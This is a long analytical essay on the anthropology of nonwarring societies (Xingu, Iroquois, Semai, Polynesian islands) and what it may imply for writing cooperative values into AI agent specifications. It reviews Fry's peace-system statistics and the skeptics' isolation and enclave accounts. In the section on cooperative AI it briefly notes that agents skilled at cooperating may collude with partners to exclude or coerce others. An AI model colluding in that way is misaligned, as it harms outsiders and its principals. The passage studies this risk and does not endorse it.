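# What the anthropology of nonwarring societies implies for specifying cooperative AI values

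## What nonwarring societies are, and how an AI agent's values are specified

A nonwarring society is a human society that does not make war. Anthropologists have described dozens of them, and have debated since the 1940s how they arise and what keeps them from war. Companies that build AI systems write documents stating how those systems should behave, and the systems increasingly act alongside others that different people own and instruct. Human groups in a comparable position have sometimes fought and sometimes found ways not to, so developers might find norms in their record to include in these documents. It is harder to determine whether anything in that record applies to AI systems, and the first step is to establish exactly what nonwarring societies lack.

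### War, violence and good relations

The anthropologist Douglas Fry defines war as "relatively impersonal lethal aggression between communities". Fry, Souillac and colleagues (2021), in *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships*, use this definition to compare societies because it applies to bands and tribes as well as kingdoms and nations. It excludes killings within a community and killings aimed at a particular person for something that person did, so homicide, execution and personal feud do not count as war. Kelly (2000), in *Warless Societies and the Origin of War*, does count feud as war, because avengers may kill any member of the killer's group.

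The Gebusi of Papua New Guinea show that a society without war can still be very violent. In the 1980s, about 450 Gebusi lived in small, scattered longhouse communities. They blamed deaths from illness on sorcery. A spirit medium named the sorcerer, divination confirmed the guilt, and the dead person's relatives might then ambush and kill the accused. Kelly gives their homicide rate for 1963 to 1982 as 419 per 100,000 people a year, against 4 to 6 in a sample of African farming societies. But the killers targeted only the accused. In one case that the ethnographer Bruce Knauft recorded, the dead man's kin shot arrows at the execution party until his widow called on them to let his death be enough. The attackers shouted back that they had not come to shoot anyone else, and no revenge followed. Knauft and Malbrancke (2017), in *HFG Final Report 2017*, later traced all 68 deaths in their study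 community from 1980 onward and found no killing after 1989.

A people can also avoid both war and violence and still be on poor terms with its neighbors. Ethnographers describe the Semai of peninsular Malaysia as abhorring all violence. But Glowacki (2022), in *The Evolution of Peace*, cites the ethnographer Robert Dentan's account that the Semai fear attack by outsiders and teach their children to shun strangers, and that one man told him they would drive the Malays off their land if they had weapons. Glowacki therefore keeps the word "peace" for groups that are in regular contact, rarely meet with violence, do not expect it, and get along without a threat making them do so. The Copper Inuit of the Arctic, whom anthropologists often cite as a people without war, had hardly any such contact to judge, since some 500 miles of barren coast separated them from their nearest neighbors.

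Good relations are easier to see in a peace system, a cluster of neighboring societies that do not make war on each other. The anthropologist Thomas Gregor applied the term in 1994 to ten tribes of the upper Xingu River in Brazil, who belong to four language groups and trade, intermarry and hold ceremonies together. Fry (2009), in *Anthropological insights for creating non-warring social systems*, extended it to Aboriginal Australia and the European Union. The definition covers only relations among the members, so a peace system may contain no nonwarring society. For example, Fry and colleagues include the United States since 1865, because its states have not fought one another, although the country has fought many wars abroad.

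### Where the study came from, and why it is unsettled

In *Warfare is Only an Invention*, Margaret Mead (1940) made the field's founding claim, that people invented war, as they did writing and trial by jury, and that a people without the idea cannot wage it. She described the Eskimo as having plenty of fights, wife theft and murder but no war, so violent passions alone could not explain it. The Andaman Islanders lived at least as simply but fought pitched battles, which showed that a low level of social organization did not rule war out. Ethnographies of single peoples followed, including Dentan's of the Semai in 1968, and in 1978 David Fabbro compared seven peaceful societies. His was the only empirical study of such societies among some 400 pieces in the *Journal of Peace Research* between 1964 and 1980. Kelly (2000) reexamined Fabbro's cases, found a good deal of killing in several of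 them, and asked what separates war from other killing. In *The Human Potential for Peace* (2006) and later work on peace systems, Fry turned attention to how neighboring societies get along. In *The Anthropology of Peace and Nonviolence*, Sponsel (2017) counted well over a hundred documented nonviolent and peaceful societies.

Anthropologists still disagree, partly because the evidence is mixed. Kelly notes that archaeologists have found almost no clear sign of war before farming, apart from one site in Nubia, whereas Carol Ember's 1978 survey of thirty-one recent hunter-gatherer societies found war at least once every two years in 64 percent of them. Homicide rates are also hard to interpret in small populations, where a few killings produce a high rate. Two recorded killings among the Semai between 1955 and 1977, in a study population of 300, give a rate of about 30 per 100,000 a year.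 Sponsel rejects such figures as inflated and calls his opponents "apologists for war". The disagreement about causes matters most for AI, because a developer can copy a society's practices but not its geographic position. Fry and colleagues give most weight to what societies do, above all their shared norms, whereas Glowacki names isolation and subordination to stronger neighbors as the two main explanations for warlessness in small-scale societies.

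### How developers set an agent's values

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, often alongside other such systems. It might search a company's files, write and run a program, message a supplier's agent and place an order, choosing each step based on the last result. Most current agents run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. An agent's "values" are its stable tendencies to choose some actions over others, whether or not it feels anything.

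Developers usually begin with a specification, a written statement of how a model should behave. Anthropic publishes one for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls itself a detailed description of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behavior. The document affects Claude mainly through training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it directly to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. Synthetic data are texts that a model writes for training, such as sample conversations in which an assistant behaves as the document asks. For ranking, a model typically produces several answers to one request, a grader orders them by how well they fit the document, and training makes answers like the better ones more likely. A sentence in a specification can have little effect through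 ranking unless it helps a person or program tell a better answer from a worse one.

An agent also receives instructions from the business that builds a product on the model and from the person using that product. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers the company's specification and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. A disposition to cooperate can therefore come from the model's developer or from whoever deploys the agent, and the two may conflict, for instance when a client tells an agent to get the lowest price whatever happens to the supplier.

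Finally, developers test whether the model follows its specification. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reported overall compliance of 72 percent for GPT-4o, 80 percent for o3, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Compliance improved, but even the best models fell more than ten points short of full compliance. A written norm is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will act, and the same is true of a people's stated ideals.

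### What cooperative AI studies

The field of cooperative AI studies how AI systems can cooperate with people and with each other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out its early agenda and defines it as research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The paper groups the necessary capabilities under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrates them with traffic. A self-driving car that has to cross several lanes needs another car to make room. The second car may do so only if the first can commit to moving on instead of staying in the second car's lane. If no single car can bring this about, a rule of the road might. The paper counts informal norms as institutions, along with courts and legal systems.

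They also warn that agents can use skill at cooperating to exclude or coerce others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) repeats the warning and adds that machines can cooperate because of objectives, incentives, permissions and rules, without any goodwill. An agent that works well with its partners may be colluding with them against everyone else, much as the societies in a peace system may fight outsiders.

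*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) examines mixed-motive settings, in which the parties share some interests and clash over others. In early 2025, AI systems did not yet meet in such settings in large numbers, and researchers had tried their methods for steering agents toward cooperation only in fairly simple environments. The paper also argues that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help where private, self-interested actors develop their agents independently. This limits what any specification can achieve, because a company's document governs only that company's models.

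Other researchers study where agents' norms come from. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes between designers giving agents norms in advance and letting norms emerge as agents interact, and describes a hybrid in which agents adapt the norms they are given. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers simulations in which local exchanges between language models led to conventions accepted by the whole population. *Reading the Room* (2026) is about normative competence, a model's ability to recognize and follow the norms of a setting. According to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), agents do not yet form a society, however often they interact, when they meet on the open internet through ad hoc channels with no common rules and no way to settle disputes.

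### Three tests for a lesson

Almost no published work connects this literature to the anthropology of nonwarring societies. Dafoe and colleagues list political science, law, economics, sociology, psychology and neuroscience among the sciences that could help, but not anthropology. The closest work is perhaps *Words that Represent Peace* (2024), which draws on Fry and colleagues' account of peace systems, but its model scores how peaceful countries are and has no bearing on how an AI agent should behave. Most comparisons between the two fields are therefore inferences, labeled as such in the sections below. A proposed lesson must pass three tests before it belongs in a specification.

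The mechanism needs to have caused the peace. The Copper Inuit had nobody within reach to raid, so a norm against raiding would do little to explain their peace. The order of events matters too. The Iroquois nations of northeastern North America traded extensively with one another under their confederacy, but Fry and colleagues report that they had exchanged almost nothing before it, so trade may have helped to keep that peace but can hardly have started it.

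A developer must also be able to state the mechanism precisely enough to train or test an agent on it. The Xingu tribes hold that aggression is immoral. To apply this belief, a developer would have to decide whether an agent commits aggression when it outbids a rival, withholds data or reports another agent's mistake. A custom that Mead describes from Bali needs much less interpretation. Two people with a serious quarrel could register it at the temple and swear never to have anything to do with each other again. A tester could check whether two agents had registered a dispute and whether either contacted the other afterward. But the Balinese custom requires a temple, and some other precise mechanisms also depend on an institution outside the agents. A developer cannot supply that institution by writing a better description of an agent's character.

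The conditions the mechanism depends on must also hold for AI agents. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), a method for rerunning studies of human groups with AI agents, starts from the premise that the two differ fundamentally and that researchers have to account for the differences when they translate a study. According to Dentan, for example, the Semai believe that fighting back is useless because one only gets hurt again. That reasoning depends on having a body and one life. An agent that its operator can restart from a saved copy has no equivalent stake, so it would need some other reason to follow the same words in a specification. This last point is an inference, since no experiment has compared the two cases.

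## The view that peace rests on shared norms, identity and ritual

Fry, Gregor, Sponsel and the philosopher Geneviève Souillac argue that neighboring peoples stay at peace mainly because they share rules against war, think of themselves as one people as well as several, and renew both the rules and the sense of belonging in ceremonies. They accept that trade and common enemies matter too, but Fry and colleagues argue against the presumption that "material factors predominate".

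### Why these anthropologists start from values

Some peoples had both the means and a reason to kill their enemies but held back. *War is not part and parcel of human nature* (Fry, 2014) gives the example of the Batek, hunter-gatherers of peninsular Malaysia who hunt with blowpipes and poisoned darts, and whom slave raiders used to attack. When the anthropologist Kirk Endicott asked a Batek man why his people had never used the darts on the raiders, the man answered, with some shock, "Because it would kill them!" One man's answer is weak evidence of why his ancestors held back, since running away may have been safer. But it does show what a strong norm is like for someone who holds it, because the man ruled out killing without first considering whether it would have worked.

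A comparison of the Semai with the Waorani of the Ecuadorian Amazon gives the argument more support. Clayton and Carole Robarchek worked with both peoples. The Waorani had long raided one another in cycles of revenge. Sponsel reports that the two peoples had similar cultures and ecologies but very different worldviews, and he attributes the whole difference in violence to those worldviews. He adds that the Waorani quickly gave up raiding once missionaries had shown them that they could live without it, although some killings still occurred. A change of ideas is a natural explanation when people stop fighting while their surroundings stay the same. But missionaries also bring new contacts and new dependence on outsiders, so the Waorani case does not isolate belief as the cause.

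Sponsel also draws on two broader comparisons. In Fabbro's seven peaceful societies, people lived in small, intimate communities, shared freely, decided by consensus and raised their children to be nonviolent, and they had no police, army or social classes. Because these traits occurred together, we can't tell from Fabbro's list which of them kept the peace. Bruce Bonta, who compared a larger set of societies in 1996, found six ways that peaceful peoples deal with conflict (self-restraint, negotiation, moving apart, intervention by others, meetings and humor), but he gave one of their values, firm opposition to violence, as the basic reason for their peacefulness. This explanation is nearly circular, and the statistical work below raises the same problem.

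Values can also give way when the setting changes. In the early 1950s the British recruited some Semai to fight communist insurgents, and the recruits killed when ordered to. Sponsel calls this the only known exception to Semai nonviolence, and notes that the recruits returned to their peaceful lives afterwards. The episode suggests that the norm against violence governed life among the Semai, and that a new chain of command could temporarily override it.

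### How the Upper Xingu peoples keep the peace

Gregor developed his account of peace systems from the ten peoples of the upper Xingu. Each makes something the others want. According to Indigenous Peoples in Brazil's *Xingu*, the Wauja make the large ceramic pots, only the Kamaiurá make bows from a certain hard black wood, the Carib-speaking peoples make collars and belts of snail shell and jaguar claw, and the Aweti, Mehinako and Trumai extract salt from pond lilies. The website Peaceful Societies, summarizing Fry's work, explains that this trade creates respect for the neighbors' skill as well as a need for their goods. The villages still obtain their pots from the Wauja even though they now have metal kettles and buckets, so need alone would not explain why the trade continues.

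Much of the trade takes place in a ceremony the Kalapalo call *uluki*. *Exchange, Friendship and Regional Relations in the Upper Xingu* describes a visit by a party of Kalapalo to a Kuikuro village. The visitors chose the date and gave their hosts three days' notice. They walked in single file behind three chiefs, and the host chiefs welcomed them with formal speeches and served them fish, porridge and manioc bread. The visiting chiefs then handed over shell necklaces and belts. They would name the return payment only on the last day, so the hosts began the exchange in debt. Wrestling followed, and opponents embraced at the end of each bout. General trading started only after the wrestling. A visitor who wanted to trade gave an object to one of the chiefs and could say what he or she wanted for it. The chief laid it on the ground, and the host chief facing him picked it up and offered it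 to his own people. The hosts were then due to make a return visit, perhaps years later, and because every visit calls for another, the villages never finish settling accounts.

Marriage also ties the villages together. Around 30 to 35 percent of the adults in each tribe have a spouse from another tribe, so a raid on a neighboring village would endanger many of the raiders' own relatives. Children of these marriages usually speak both parents' languages fluently, and some young people speak four or five.

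The largest joint ceremony, the Kwarup, honors dead chiefs. The host village sets up a decorated section of tree trunk for each of the dead and sends messengers to invite the other villages. On the last night, the hosts weep over the trunks while the guests come in, camp by camp, with wood to rekindle the fires in front of them. In the morning the hosts wrestle each visiting village in turn. In another ceremony, the Jawari, men from different peoples take turns throwing darts at each other's legs from about six meters. Balls of wax blunt the tips, each man may shelter behind a bundle of sticks, and at the end the players break and burn several of the darts. Both ceremonies bring rivalry between villages into the open under rules that prevent deaths. They also leave the separate identities intact, and *Indigenous Peoples in Brazil* describes them as celebrating both the differences among the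 peoples and the society they form together.

The anthropologist Emilienne Ireland, whose work Fry cites, found that the Xingu peoples see aggression as a pathetic failure of leadership and self-control, and that blood disgusts them. Warriors gain no prestige. Gregor wrote that a good citizen there responds to "the moral imperative of peace and the aesthetics of behaviour", meaning that people find violence ugly as well as wrong. They also see themselves as civilized in contrast to violent tribes outside the system, whom they have at times fought.

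Marina Vanzolini, who did fieldwork among the Aweti, doubts in *Peace and Knowledge Politics in the Upper Xingu* (2016) that a pacifist ideology explains the restraint. She starts with sorcery, which the Xingu peoples blame for every death. They usually suspect another Xinguan, often someone close to the victim, and in the past the dead person's relatives would often ambush and kill the man they suspected. Gregor had argued that fear of such an accusation makes people behave well. Vanzolini answers with his own findings among the Mehinako, where every man was considered a witch by at least one informant and all the informants named the same two men. If good conduct doesn't protect people from suspicion, fear of suspicion gives them little reason to behave well. She also points out that Xinguans treat accusations as antisocial and damaging.

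Vanzolini attributes the small scale of the violence to how the Aweti treat knowledge. They have no public procedure for establishing who is guilty. Each family, including the accused man's, keeps its own version of events, and the village as a whole never accepts one of them as true. An avenger can therefore persuade only a few men to join him. Vanzolini admits that she cannot establish this effect scientifically, and no one seems to have tested it elsewhere. Her objection weakens Gregor's claim about sorcery but not the argument that marriages, trade and ceremonies help keep the peace. The killings she describes also fall outside Fry's definition of war.

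A harder problem she raises is that most of the ethnographies date from after Brazilian government bases arrived in the mid-twentieth century. She argues that the bases froze group boundaries that had kept shifting as sorcery led to war and war to sorcery. If she is right, these ethnographies describe a peace that the Brazilian state had already helped to stabilize.

### The Iroquois League and the Nordic states

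The origins of the Xingu peace are obscure, but the Iroquois peace followed a known period of war. The Seneca, Cayuga, Onondaga, Oneida and Mohawk fought chronic wars and feuds before they formed a league whose members gave up war with one another for more than 300 years.

The five Iroquois nations built their League largely by extending institutions they already had. Iroquois families lived together in longhouses, and the founders described the nations as five related families under one roof. Members remained Mohawk or Seneca but also became kin in a larger household. Villages and tribes already governed themselves through councils, so the nations added a Council of Chiefs above them, which discussed disputes until it reached consensus. Fry and colleagues write that the League promoted norms of respect for others, restraint in showing hostility, decision by consensus, and putting the common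 good ahead of purely local interests.

Stories and rites reminded people of these norms. In the League's founding story, the prophet Deganawidah, known as the Peacemaker, united the nations and buried their weapons under a great tree of peace. Every council meeting opened with a recitation of this story. When a chief died, one side of the League consoled the other in condolence rites. A death was dangerous because these peoples had been used to avenging their dead, and the rites gave them another way to respond to grief.

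The Nordic states are a modern example. They fought one another for centuries but have not done so since 1815. Norway became independent of Sweden in 1905 without fighting, and mediation settled a dispute between Sweden and Finland over the strategically placed Åland Islands, which remain neutral and demilitarized. Fry and colleagues attribute this record to values that favor negotiation, consensus and the rule of law, and to a Nordic identity that emerged over time. The countries founded a joint body, the Nordic Council, only in 1952, so it cannot have started the peace.

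### Eight features and a statistical test

From cases like these, Fry and his colleagues drew up a list of features that they expected to find in peace systems:

1. an overarching identity in addition to local ones;
2. interconnectedness, meaning friendly ties such as intermarriage, trade, political contact and a good shared history;
3. interdependence for security, natural resources or economic goods;
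4. values and norms that oppose war and favor peace;
5. myths, rituals and symbols that reinforce those values;
6. superordinate institutions;
7. nonviolent ways of managing conflict between groups;
8. leaders with a vision of peace.

The list is a selection. Scientific American's *Peace Is More Than War's Absence* reports that the wider research project behind the study began with a review that identified 72 variables linked to lasting peace.

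To test the eight features, the team found 16 well-documented peace systems, nearly all that anthropologists know of, ranging from bands to nations. For comparison, they used the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 societies chosen to represent the world's cultural regions. They picked 33 of these at random, replacing any that belonged to a known peace system, then dropped three that lacked usable sources in English, which left 30. The researchers read ethnographic and historical works on all 46 cases, looking at each society together with its neighbors. They scored each feature, along with four related to war, from 1 (none) to 4 (strong, or many for features such as rituals).

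They compared the two groups with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the cases from lowest to highest and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Feature | Peace systems (mean) | Comparison cases (mean) | p-value |
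|---|---|---|---|
| Overarching identity | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.003 |
| Interconnectedness | 3.03 | 2.49 | below 0.001 |
| Interdependence | 3.01 | 2.33 | 0.003 |
| Nonwarring values and norms | 3.67 | 2.84 | below 0.001 |
| Nonwarring myths, rituals and symbols | 2.99 | 2.50 | 0.004 |
| Superordinate institutions | 2.91 | 2.47 | 0.064 |
| Conflict management | 2.78 | 2.55 | 0.093 |
| Peace leadership | 3.05 | 2.61 | 0.019 |
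| Ethnocentrism | 2.36 | 2.73 | 0.082 |
| Warring values and norms | 1.93 | 2.97 | 0.002 |
| War myths, rituals and symbols | 2.03 | 2.54 | 0.003 |
| War leadership | 2.59 | 3.12 | 0.041 |

Six of the eight features, all but superordinate institutions and conflict management, were significantly stronger in peace systems. Nonwarring values and norms had the highest mean, but the comparison cases also scored 2.84 on them, close to "moderate". The comparison cases' warlike norms were about as strong (2.97), whereas in peace systems the peaceful norms far outweighed the warlike ones. If this pattern carries over to AI agents, which is only an inference, a rule to cooperate would do little in a specification that gives equal weight to winning.

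The team also tested parts of some features separately. The groups did not differ significantly on two mechanisms that stand out in the case studies. Intermarriage, which is prominent in the Xingu, scored 2.72 against 2.27 (p = 0.060), and peace myths, such as the story of the Peacemaker, scored 2.76 against 2.40 (p = 0.077). The difference in political ties was far from significant (p = 0.691). The groups did differ significantly on peace rituals (3.02 against 2.32), economic interdependence (3.27 against 2.38) and a good shared history (3.30 against 2.71). The difference in security interdependence only just reached significance (2.84 against 2.32, p = 0.050).

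Finally, the researchers ranked the features with a random forest, a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases into piles with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a case scores above 3 on nonwarring norms. A good question produces piles made up mostly of peace systems or mostly of comparison cases. A pile's impurity is usually measured as the chance that two cases drawn from it at random, with replacement, belong to different groups. With 16 peace systems and 30 comparison cases, impurity starts at 1 − (16/46)² − (30/46)², or about 0.45. Suppose one question put 14 peace systems and 4 comparison cases in one pile, and the remaining 2 and 26 in the other. The average impurity, weighted by pile size, would fall to about 0.22, and the drop would count toward the importance score of the feature in the question. The team grew 2,000 trees, each from a random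 part of the data. A feature's score is its share of the total drop in impurity across all the trees, so the scores add up to 1.

Adding up the published scores by family gives this ranking:

| Family | Scores of its parts | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and values | norms 0.213, values 0.095 | 0.308 |
| Interdependence | security 0.094, economic 0.077, ecological 0.046 | 0.217 |
| Rituals and symbols | rituals 0.110, symbols 0.029 | 0.139 |
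| Interconnectedness | shared history 0.074, economic ties 0.052 | 0.126 |
| Superordinate institutions | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Peace leadership | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Overarching identity | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Conflict management through councils and meetings | 0.028 | 0.028 |

Norms score highest by a wide margin, and rituals are the second-highest single item. Identity ranks only tenth of thirteen items, although UNCG Research Magazine's *A Sustainable Peace* (2021), from Fry and Souillac's own university, reported that overarching identities "also ranked highly". The low score does not necessarily mean that identity is unimportant. When two features rise and fall together, the decision trees can use either one, so the importance is split between them, and identity correlated positively with all seven other features. Families with several items also have more chances to add to their total score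 than a family with one.

Institutions rank fifth among the single items even though the two groups did not differ significantly on them, possibly because the scores varied so widely. Among the peace systems, the standard deviation was 1.39, close to the maximum on a four-point scale, so many of these systems must have had either strong institutions or none. Fry and colleagues suggest that such institutions may matter mainly in more complex societies, and that a sample mixing bands with nations would hide this. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that institutions are unnecessary for peace.

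### How much the numbers can bear

The most serious doubt is about nonwarring norms, the feature that ranked highest. The researchers defined peace systems as neighbors who do not make war on each other, and then found that such neighbors have norms against war. But ethnographers often infer norms from behavior. If neighbors have not fought for generations and talk of war with disgust, a coder will give them a high score for nonwarring norms, and that score will then predict the peace it was partly based on. This is less of a problem for trade and intermarriage, because an observer can count marriages without knowing whether the villages fight. Records of norms from before a period of peace or war began would help, but the study has none.

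The choice of cases and sources adds to the doubt. Fry took his hypotheses partly from the Xingu, the Iroquois, the peoples of peninsular Malaysia, the Nilgiri Hills of India and the European Union, which were then also available as test cases. The researchers compiled a separate reading list for each peace system but used only the main sources in a standard bibliography for the comparison cases. Much of the writing on peace systems comes from scholars who went looking for peaceful customs. A general ethnography of a warlike people may omit its peace rituals, leading a coder to score them too low. In the main text of the article, Fry and colleagues mention neither blind coding nor a check on whether two coders agreed. Coders who knew which group a case belonged to could have unintentionally favored the expected answer.

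The statistics have smaller problems. Fry and colleagues replaced missing scores with mean values, which makes cases look more alike than they are. This may be one reason the comparison cases had a standard deviation of only 0.193 for conflict management, though averaging several kinds of conflict management into one score would also narrow the spread. The two rounds of group comparisons include 24 tests, and at a threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty tests will look significant by chance when there is no real difference. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.002. Nonwarring norms, nonwarring values, peace rituals and a good shared history are still significant at that threshold. Identity and overall interdependence, both at 0.003, are just above it, and leadership is well above it. This correction is strict because many of the tests overlap.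 Fry and colleagues also warn that a sample of only 16 peace systems may have hidden real differences in intermarriage and conflict management.

The random forest does not provide independent confirmation, because the researchers gave it the features that had already separated the same 46 cases, plus institutions. They also report no accuracy on cases held back from training. The ranking did not include intermarriage or peace myths, so it cannot show that they matter less than the features it did include.

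One pattern in the data is evidence against the idea that all eight features form a single package. The researchers measured the correlation between each pair of features, on a scale from −1 to 1. Institutions correlated strongly with conflict management (0.694), and peaceful norms correlated with peaceful rituals (0.434). But norms had almost no correlation with institutions (0.078) or conflict management (0.105). In this sample, knowing that a group of neighbors had strong peaceful norms barely helped predict whether they had shared institutions such as a common council.

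Peace Science Digest's *Existing Peace Systems Demonstrate Peaceful Intergroup and International Relationships Are Possible* recommends that peacebuilders strengthen the features of peace systems that a society already has and build those it lacks. The existence of peace systems refutes the claim that neighbors must always fight. But the claim that adding a feature will bring peace needs evidence about whether the feature or the peace came first.

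### Which features came first

Fry and colleagues give identity a smaller role than the case studies might suggest. They think a shared identity usually grows slowly and helps to maintain a peace that already exists. Italians came to feel Italian only after unification, and the delegates who drafted the United States Constitution still thought of themselves first as Virginians or New Yorkers.

An outside threat often precedes peace. Fear of foreign powers pushed the Swiss cantons together, and fear of Austria did the same for the Italian states. Georgia, with hostile neighbors on two sides, was among the first states to ratify the U.S. Constitution. Leaders can also start the move toward peace, as Jean Monnet did in Europe after the Second World War. Trade typically flourishes after peace. The European Union is the one clear exception in the sample, because its founders deliberately tied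 their economies together, beginning with coal and steel, to prevent another war.

These observations are provisional, according to the researchers, and rest mostly on states that merged into larger ones. Among the Xingu, the Malaysian peoples, the Nilgiri tribes and the Cree and Innu bands of Labrador, peace was already in place when the first ethnographers arrived, so its origins will probably stay unknown. The American example also counts against the argument. By 1789 the states had a common threat, persuasive leaders and a joint government, but they still went to war with each other in 1861, so these early drivers were not enough to keep the peace.

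Fry and colleagues suggest an order for identity, outside threat, leadership and trade, but not for norms, the feature with the highest scores. The Iroquois come closest to a case in which norms came first, since in their founding story the Peacemaker's message comes before the League. But that story is the League's own account, which its council recited to keep the peace, so although it is good evidence of what the Iroquois valued once they had a league, it is much weaker evidence of what persuaded five warring nations to form one.

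## The view that many peaceful societies were isolated, weak or under outside control

Other anthropologists think the best-known peaceful peoples are poor evidence for the power of norms, because those peoples either had nobody to fight or could not have won. Elman Service wrote in 1971 that the hunter-gatherer bands of his day lived among stronger neighbors who would punish them for any breach of the peace. He proposed calling these bands "The Helpless People" or "The Defeated People". Jürg Helbling argued in 2006 that most small societies without war are enclaves, militarily weak groups that have retreated into forests and mountains. In *War Before Civilization* (1996), Lawrence Keeley disputed the broader belief that small societies fought rarely and harmlessly, estimating that tribal wars often killed a larger share of the population each year than the wars of modern states.

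Glowacki, who draws on all three explanations, points out that raiders risk little. In societies without formal leaders, a few young men can set out without their community's consent or even its knowledge. They ambush one or two people who are fetching water or leaving the village in the morning, and they rarely lose a man. If raiding carries so little risk, peace between neighbors needs an explanation, and distance and fear of a stronger power are the simplest ones. Glowacki doesn't treat trade and marriage between two groups as proof of peace, since people often keep dealing with individuals from a group their own side is fighting.

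If the skeptics are right, the strong peaceful norms that Fry and colleagues found in peace systems could be a result of peace. People who for generations have had no chance to fight may come to regard fighting as wrong. A developer who wrote these norms into a specification would then copy an effect of peace without its cause.

### Isolation

The best numbers on isolation come from Stephen Younger's 2008 comparison of 35 Polynesian islands before European contact. Their populations ranged from 124 on Nukuoro to perhaps 100,000 on Hawaii. According to Peaceful Societies, eight of the islands with fewer than 1,000 people were more than 100 kilometers from their nearest inhabited neighbor, and seven of the eight were relatively peaceful. A canoe could cover that distance in about a day, so the islanders could still visit one another, but a surprise raid would have been difficult.

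Distance made no such difference on the larger islands, where people could fight neighbors on the same island. Isolation removes outside enemies, but it doesn't keep people from fighting among themselves. Younger thinks that people on small islands had less to fight over. Food was more evenly spread and chiefs had little power worth seizing. In his Polynesian data, competition for status and power caused more violence than competition for resources. Without a strong chief to settle their quarrels, people on these small islands relied on norms of restraint. Norms therefore help explain peace even in the leading study of isolation, and Younger calls distance and small populations "conditions" for peace, not causes of it.

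In *Violence and Warfare in the Pre-Contact Caroline Islands*, Younger then looked at a part of Micronesia whose people were exceptional navigators. He rated warfare on 28 islands from 0 (none, or only a few wars in several centuries) to 4 (essentially continuous). The 19 islands with fewer than 1,000 people averaged 1.9, and the nine larger ones averaged 3.3. Larger populations again had more war, but the Carolines barely test the effect of distance, because only two of the small islands lay more than 100 kilometers from a neighbor. Younger could rate just one of them, Namonuito, whose people had little violence and abandoned their home island when others threatened to invade. Mwoakilloa, with 200 people and 96 kilometers of open sea around it, had high rates of both killing and war. Younger concludes that a small population and isolation do not guarantee peace, especially where people can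 sail well.

Scholars may also have overestimated how peaceful some remote islands were. In 1799, the crew of a ship that called at Puluwat, in the Caroline Islands, found "a mild pacific people", but the region's oral traditions describe the Puluwatese as exceptionally aggressive. In *A Not So Perfect Peace*, Betzig and Wichimai used early ethnographies and islanders' recollections to reconstruct the history of Ifaluk, another of the Caroline Islands. They found that life there had been violent in many respects, although many writers had called the Caroline Islanders nonviolent.

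The Arctic provides a closer comparison because the Inuit groups there shared much of their way of life. Unlike the remote Copper Inuit, Inuit groups who lived near other groups often fought, and Glowacki cites Ernest Burch's finding that many people died in these clashes. This supports isolation as the explanation for the Copper Inuit's peace.

### Enclaves

Far more of the standard examples fall under the second explanation, enclavement. Glowacki names the Semai and Batek of Malaysia, the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo forest, the !Kung, Ju/'hoansi and G/wi of the Kalahari, the Paliyans of southern India and the Amish of North America. All of them are surrounded by more powerful neighbors. Much of the literature on peaceful societies is about these groups, so if enclavement explains them all, few nonwarring societies remain as evidence for anything else.

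Living in an enclave gives a weak people a good reason not to attack a strong one, but it gives a Semai band no reason to spare another Semai band that is just as weak, unless the stronger power also punishes fighting among its subjects. The explanation also fits the Amish badly. They inherited their refusal to fight from the Anabaptists, a sixteenth-century Christian movement that refused on religious grounds. A wish to avoid defeat does not explain why Anabaptists kept this doctrine while European rulers were executing them.

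The Waorani of Ecuador are a stronger counterexample, because they were weak and fought everyone. *Reciprocities and Realities* (Robarchek and Robarchek 1998) reports that they numbered fewer than 700 and, unlike their neighbors, had no firearms. They held some 8,000 square miles of forest with nine-foot hardwood spears and a fearsome reputation, and they killed outsiders who entered it. More than 40 percent of Waorani deaths came from raids among themselves, and nearly 20 percent more from clashes with outsiders. Being few and poorly armed therefore does not make a people peaceful. A skeptic can answer that nobody could punish the Waorani, since the region lay largely beyond the Ecuadorian state's control. But this narrows the claim to one that peace comes from having a neighbor able and willing to retaliate, and a researcher has to show that such a neighbor existed for each peaceful society.

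Statistics can't settle the question. *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* reports that societies without war are too rare to compare with the rest, so it examines what makes war more or less frequent instead. The debate between the two camps has therefore come to depend on individual cases, above all the Semai.

### The Semai

In the early 1970s about 13,000 Semai lived in the mountains of the Malay Peninsula, in bands that seldom exceeded 100 people. They grew rice and manioc and hunted small game with blowpipes. Robarchek and Robarchek, who lived with them, saw no fights between adults, and husbands did not beat their wives, nor did parents beat their children. A hunter who killed a large animal divided it equally among all the households. The Semai believe that refusing someone's request, especially for food, endangers that person's life by putting them in a state called *pehunan*,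 which leaves them open to illness, snakebite and attack by spirits.

Relatives restrain individuals too. Robarchek and Robarchek, in *Cultures of War and Peace*, describe a wide circle of kin who support a person in disputes but also oversee that person's conduct. The Semai fear these relatives' disapproval. Headmen can only persuade. When a quarrel does not die down, some communities hold a *bicaraa'*, a town meeting that hears the dispute and may order compensation. In *This is Passion, and Where it Goes*, Dentan explains that a man who suspects his wife of an affair might first withdraw, then ask the couple for gifts as a sign that they still respect him, and only then take the matter to the headman. Speakers at the meetings repeatedly stress how much people need one another. The system can fail, and one villager told Dentan that a suicide could be a sign that someone had found a *bicaraa'*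 decision unsatisfactory.

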